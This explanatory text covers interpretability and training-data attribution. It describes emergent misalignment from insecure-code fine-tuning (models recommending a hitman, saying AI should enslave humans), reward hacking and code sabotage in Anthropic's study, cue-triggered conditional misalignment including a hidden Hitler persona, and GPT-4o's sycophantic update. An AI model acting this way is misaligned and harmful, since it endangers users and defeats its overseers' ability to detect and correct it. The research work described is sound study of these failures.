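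### Which heads to keep and which to remove

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searches for components that can preserve a behaviour when everything else is patched. The method gives each component a score and, at each training step, randomly chooses how many components to keep. The highest-scoring components mostly keep their normal values, while the others mostly take values from a different prompt. The method then adjusts the scores to make the original answer more likely.

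The same scores have to work for every number of components, so the method produces a single ordering. The best ten components always include the best five, like the nested Russian dolls the method is named after. This avoids running a separate search for each size.

When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, their method led a public benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against the share of components kept. A group of components that reproduced the model's normal logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often produced a much larger difference than the whole model did. This can happen when the selection leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues called negative name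 movers.

Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and also report a measure that counts correct answers and gives small groups more weight. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, does well on that measure too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared it with their own method on the benchmark's 12 cases, using a measure that penalises any departure from the model's normal behaviour. Their own method scored 9.1 out of 12, and Matryoshka attribution scored 1.0. But Matryoshka attribution preserved more of the behaviour with small groups of components, and this lead did not come from overshooting.

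Each method tends to do best on the kind of test it was trained for. JuntaLearner patches the selected heads, while Matryoshka attribution patches everything else. This difference matters when heads have backups. If either of two heads can supply a name, keeping one preserves the answer, but removing the answer requires disabling both.

Arora and colleagues also say that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not apply to their method, because its scores need not be complete or linear and it optimises directly for a task the researcher specifies, as Bilodeau and colleagues had advised. This is a fair reply, but optimising for a specified task also limits what we can learn from the ordering, since a good ordering for preserving an answer may be a poor guide to removing it.

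### Lesions in a chip and a game-playing network

Neuroscientists tested this kind of reasoning on artificial systems before anyone found backup name movers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They disabled its transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might damage parts of a brain, and checked which games still started.

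Disabling a transistor often made no difference, and often it stopped all three games, but some transistors were needed for only one game. Engineers know that the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that are not specific to any game. A researcher who didn't know this could have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor", with sound evidence that the game would not start without it.

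The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed on this chip, but not what those transistors did. A transistor that seems specific to one of the three games might also be needed for a fourth. The net scores for attention heads have the same limit, because a head that seems specific to choosing names has been tested on only a few other tasks.

Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag studied interactions more directly in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022). They disabled elements of a small network that played an arcade game, one at a time and in combination, and scored each element by its Shapley value. Disabling one element at a time gave biased results and missed contributions that the combinations revealed.

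The two-head example shows how this can happen. Together the heads add 6 to the logit difference, but disabling the main head alone lowers it by 1 and disabling the backup alone lowers it by 2, which leaves half of the effect unexplained. The Shapley values, 2.5 for the main head and 3.5 for the backup, add up to the full 6. The backup's value is larger because half of each average comes from a model in which the other head is already disabled. This average is useful for planning for damage to the network, but in the undamaged run the main head added 4 and the backup added 2.

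## The same training examples, different effects on a model

The name movers in GPT-2 small and their backups formed during training, without anyone designing them. Software repeatedly adjusted the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the training text more probable. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers may therefore have to study the examples it learned from. They can also change some of those examples, retrain the model and compare the results. They have found that identical examples can have very different effects depending on the text around them.

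### Insecure code, with and without a reason

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new tasks.

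It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. The researchers asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another copy of GPT-4o to score how harmful the answers were. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It suggested that a user who was fed up with a husband should consider hiring a hitman, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The team first reported the finding in February 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*: a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour comes to behave badly in many unrelated situations. (The researchers selected the eight questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see a harmful answer.)

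The team also trained three kinds of control model. The first learned from secure code. The second learned to comply with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The third learned from the same insecure code as the original model, but in its examples the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. This third model gave almost no harmful answers to the eight questions.

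The third control is the most informative, because the assistant's half of every example was the same. Insecure code was therefore not enough to produce the misbehaviour. But it was needed, since secure code written for users with ordinary requests did not produce it either. The results for GPT-4o form most of a two-by-two table:

| | User asks for ordinary help | User asks for insecure code for a class |
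|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes insecure code | 20% | About 0% |
| Assistant writes secure code | About 0% | – |

None of the controls fills the last cell, which would need training examples in which an assistant gives secure code to a teacher who asked for insecure code. If the rate of misbehaviour there is also about zero, the whole 20 points come from the interaction between the insecure code and the lack of a stated reason, and no share belongs to either by itself. The code explains why this model misbehaved when the one trained on secure code did not, and the lack of a stated reason explains why it misbehaved when the classroom model did not.

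### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If a sentence from the user can change what a model learns from an example, developers can add such sentences on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added to the training examples an instruction that asked for a trait they did not want, then left the instruction out when they used the model.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, half of them in Spanish and half in French. When they later gave the model ordinary requests, it replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training on the same answers, but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples. When given requests without that instruction, the new model never replied in Spanish and reliably used French. Adding a similar instruction to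 the French examples instead had the opposite result.

The method also worked on the insecure code. When every training example began with a statement that the model was a malicious, evil assistant, the fine-tuned model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer harmful answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues also tested a placebo instruction that closely resembled a working one but did not mention flaws in the code. It did not prevent the misbehaviour, which suggests that a difference between the training and testing prompts is not enough to produce the effect.

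Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the idea independently in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. One of their tests concerned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. They trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, only on programs that passed a visible test by containing its expected answer and failed on anything else. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It could still learn correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the flawed programs.

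They also looked for a way to predict which instructions would work. Instructions that more strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before training were generally better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction brought out the behaviour. But the prediction can fail badly for a particular wording. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". These small changes of wording affected what the model learned, unlike those in the shutdown experiments, which affected how an already trained model behaved.

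### A study of reward hacking at Anthropic

Tan and Wichers fine-tuned models on fixed sets of examples. In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study closer to how companies train their products. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own attempts at a task and training makes the highly scored attempts more likely. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things the scoring had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with users who had malicious aims.

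The researchers then repeated the training with prompts that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. As with the classroom requests, changing the framing affected what else the model learned.

In a variation on the study, the researchers took attempts that the model had made without permission to cheat, inserted the permission afterwards and fine-tuned a model on the edited text. This did not prevent the wider misconduct. Permission may therefore need to be in the prompt when the model produces the attempt, but the variation also replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, which could explain the result instead.

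### Why a sentence changes what the model learns

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. An assistant looks malicious if it secretly adds a flaw to a stranger's program, but helpful if it writes the same flaw for a teacher. Training makes the model more like whichever assistant would have written the examples.

One of Tan's datasets is hard to explain this way. It contained only harmless, eccentric opinions about art, music and books, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet models trained on it showed emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues propose that the model somehow detects malice in these answers. This would be circular if the only sign of perceived malice were the misbehaviour that followed, but they have further evidence, because the instruction about being malicious and evil reduced the misbehaviour in this case too.

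They also offer a more mechanical explanation, that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. Suppose a model replies in either Spanish or English and gives Spanish a probability of *p*. In standard training, the strength with which a Spanish example pushes up the model's logit for Spanish is

push = 1 − *p*

Without an instruction, *p* might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. With an instruction to speak Spanish, *p* might be 0.95, so the push is only 0.05. The model already tends to speak Spanish when instructed to, so training with the instruction does little to make it speak Spanish in general.

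To test this, Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to write in capitals when given the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish when given "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to these examples reduced how much the model learned to write in Spanish, by about as much as an explicit instruction did. The name had no connection with Spanish until the first round of training created one, so the result is good evidence that an instruction works because of how the model already tends to respond to it. But "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

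In a third line of work, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features that grow stronger when a model is trained on insecure code. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, then also becomes active in response to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have reduced emergent misalignment by suppressing such features, which is better evidence of a causal role than finding them active.

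These explanations can all be true. The features describe what changes in the model, the surprise explains how much an example changes it, and the implied intention may explain why insecure code strengthens the features for malice in particular.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

The eight questions look nothing like the training examples. Betley and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose when they made the questions look more like requests for code. Dubiński and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, used this to check whether the known remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. They call misbehaviour that appears only with such a cue *conditional misalignment*:

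| Training | Cue in the question or instructions | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for a class | A similar classroom request | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary chats | The same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
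| GPT-4o on 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |

(The last row is for one question, about being bored on the trip. The others are averages over all eight.)

The first row changes how we should interpret the original control. GPT-4.1 had still learned to misbehave when the insecure code came with a reason, but the misbehaviour now depended on a cue. The classroom wording alone does not explain this, because models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers with the same wording. The result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o's rate in the same test was only 0.3%. The code, the stated reason, the later question and the model all interact. The reason did have a protective effect, since 7.1% is far below the rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code without a reason.

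The third row shows a small effect. With the cue, the rate of harmful answers was 0.41%, or about four in a thousand. That is about ten times the rate without the cue, but the harmful answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. Mixing ordinary chat with the insecure code hid the problem more than it solved it, whereas training on ordinary chat afterwards removed most of it.

Inoculation prompting has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. When asked for their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The team then trained ten models with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without this instruction,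 four never gave the name and three gave it at most 1% of the time. When the test included the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, excluding one model in which the inoculation had failed altogether.

Other instructions also brought the name back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A developer who tested only the original instruction would miss these. But the result depends on the wording used in training. When the team trained with a different inoculating instruction, which asked for an answer a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, only very similar instructions brought the name back.

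Conditions closer to Anthropic's reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the false answers, the instruction later produced harmful answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect. In a related test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training examples was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%. With only the empty markers around the reasoning, the rate still fell from 18.4% to 6.3%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning, perhaps the format or a difference in the answers.

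Anthropic's study used the model's own attempts, included written reasoning, and concerned cheating in code, which Dubiński and colleagues consider less strongly linked to malice than a Nazi persona. Any of these features might explain why inoculation did so well in that study. The study's evaluations also left out the inoculating instruction, so the 75–90% reduction doesn't show what would happen if a user's prompt resembled that instruction.

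### Retraining without an example

In all these experiments, the researchers used a hypothesis to choose which examples to change. A developer who discovers odd behaviour in a finished model may not know which of many millions of examples contributed to it. *Training-data attribution* is the attempt to score each example by its effect on something the model does.

The most direct method is the but-for test. A researcher removes one example, trains the model again from the same starting point and checks whether the behaviour has changed. Testing each of the 6,000 examples of insecure code this way would take 6,000 extra training runs, and testing every pair would take nearly 18 million.

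Even with unlimited computing power, the scores could mislead. Suppose two identical examples state that the trams in an invented town are green, and that one of them is enough for the model to learn this. If it has seen neither, it guesses red:

| Examples removed | Model's answer | Change caused by the removal |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Green | None |
| Second copy | Green | None |
| Both copies | Red | From green to red |

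When a training set contains two copies of an example and either is enough to produce a model's answer, removing one copy at a time doesn't change the answer. Each copy therefore scores zero, even though the model would not have given this answer if both were removed. Backup components in a language model cause the same problem when components are tested one at a time. If a model instead needs two different examples to work out an answer, each gets full credit, and the scores add up to twice the real effect.

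This problem arises in practice because large training sets contain many near-duplicates. Removing any one of the 6,000 insecure programs would presumably make no visible difference to GPT-4o, but replacing them all with secure ones reduces the rate of harmful answers from 20% to about zero.

### Influence functions

Retraining a large model even once takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually estimate the result instead. The best-known method is *influence functions*, which come from statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed in 2017 how to apply them to modern neural networks.

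Training tries to minimise the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model fits its examples. We can picture the total loss as a bowl, with the trained weights at its lowest point. Removing one example tilts the bowl slightly, so the lowest point moves. The estimate is

change in the weights ≈ H⁻¹ × g

where g is the slope of the removed example's loss at the trained weights, and H is the curvature of the whole bowl. A steeper slope means a larger tilt, and in a more sharply curved bowl the lowest point moves less. The researcher then calculates how this change in the weights would affect the model's answer.

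A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the estimate works and where it goes wrong. Let there be two identical examples, each with a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is smallest when θ is 1. Training also includes a small penalty of ½ × 0.1 × θ², which pulls the weight towards zero. If *k* copies are in the training set, the lowest point is at

θ = *k* / (*k* + 0.1)

The weight is therefore 0.952 with both copies, 0.909 with one and 0 with none. At the trained weight of 0.952, the slope for each copy is 0.952 − 1 = −0.048, and the curvature is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. The influence function predicts that removing one copy changes the weight by −0.048 / 2.1 = −0.023.

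| What is removed | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| Both copies | −0.045 | −0.952 |

When one copy is removed, the influence function's estimate of the effect has the right sign and is about half the right size. When both are removed, the sum of the two estimates is about 21 times too small. The influence function correctly measures the slope of the curve at the trained weight, but the curve is almost flat there and falls steeply once both copies are gone. Lewontin made the same objection to treating a short stretch of a norm of reaction as a straight line.

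Real models add further difficulties. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. Its full curvature matrix would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also often stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and a large network's loss has many local minima.

### How well the scores predict retraining

To test a method, researchers remove random groups of training examples, add up the scores the method gave them, and see how well the totals predict what retrained models do. ContextCite used much the same test for sentences in prompts. The usual measure in both cases is a rank correlation.

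In 2019 Koh and other colleagues found that influence functions ranked the effects of groups of training examples well, mostly in simple models, even though the predicted sizes were often far off. They also showed that the accuracy of the ranking depends on the data and isn't guaranteed. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom wrote in 2025 that existing methods' estimates for large networks often correlate only weakly with the results of retraining.

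Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, made predictions close to the real results in their tests on image classifiers and language models. It works back through every step of a training run to calculate exactly how the final output responds to a small change in each example's importance. This takes a lot of computation, and the researcher has to repeat it for each output they want to study. MAGIC also still adds up a separate score for each example. In the example with one weight, it would give each copy 0.023, because that is the correct slope, and would underestimate the pair's combined effect just as badly.

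Chance is a second limit. Training usually starts from partly random weights or presents the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Dubiński's inoculated models all had the same training data and instruction, but when told to be funny in role-play, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

Such variation can easily hide the effect of a single example. Suppose that the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, and that each of the 6,000 insecure programs contributes equally to the 20 points. A researcher would need about 18 million runs with a given program and 18 million without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If removing a large group of programs lowered the rate by 10 points, two runs with the group and two without it would be enough. Changing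 a whole class of examples, as Betley and colleagues did, is therefore often much more informative than trying to score them one by one.

MAGIC avoids this variation by holding the random choices fixed, so it can help explain why one particular model gave an answer, given the order in which that model saw its examples. A developer planning to train a new model needs to know how the examples tend to affect a model across many runs, and a score from a single run may be a poor guide to that.

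### The over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

Developers also change the training process itself, often in several ways at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

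OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was mainly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, the company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

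One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This is a plausible account of an interaction, but additive effects would also explain what OpenAI observed. The company's release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Several changes could each have made the model slightly more sycophantic without anyone noticing, and their combined effect could have been large enough for users to notice. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it showed that something in the update was responsible but not which change or changes.

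To tell the two possibilities apart, OpenAI would need to train the old model with each change alone and with all of them together, then measure sycophancy in the same way every time. With three changes, the results might look like either of these invented columns:

| Version | Sycophantic answers if additive | Sycophantic answers if the changes interact |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 10% | 10% |
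| User ratings only | 14% | 14% |
| Memory only | 13% | 13% |
| Fresher data only | 12% | 12% |
| All three | 19% | 45% |

In the first column, the separate increases of 4, 3 and 2 points add up to the full increase of 9. In the second, the separate increases fall 26 points short of the full increase, and that difference would be the interaction. Training the three versions with two changes each would show whether one pair of changes was responsible. OpenAI would also need several runs of each version, because a single unlucky run could produce the 45%.

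Testing OpenAI's more specific claim about the primary reward signal requires a different experiment. If the changes did harm by weakening that signal, strengthening it while keeping all the changes should make the model much less sycophantic, and the ratings should do little harm as long as the signal stays strong. OpenAI's account reports neither kind of experiment.
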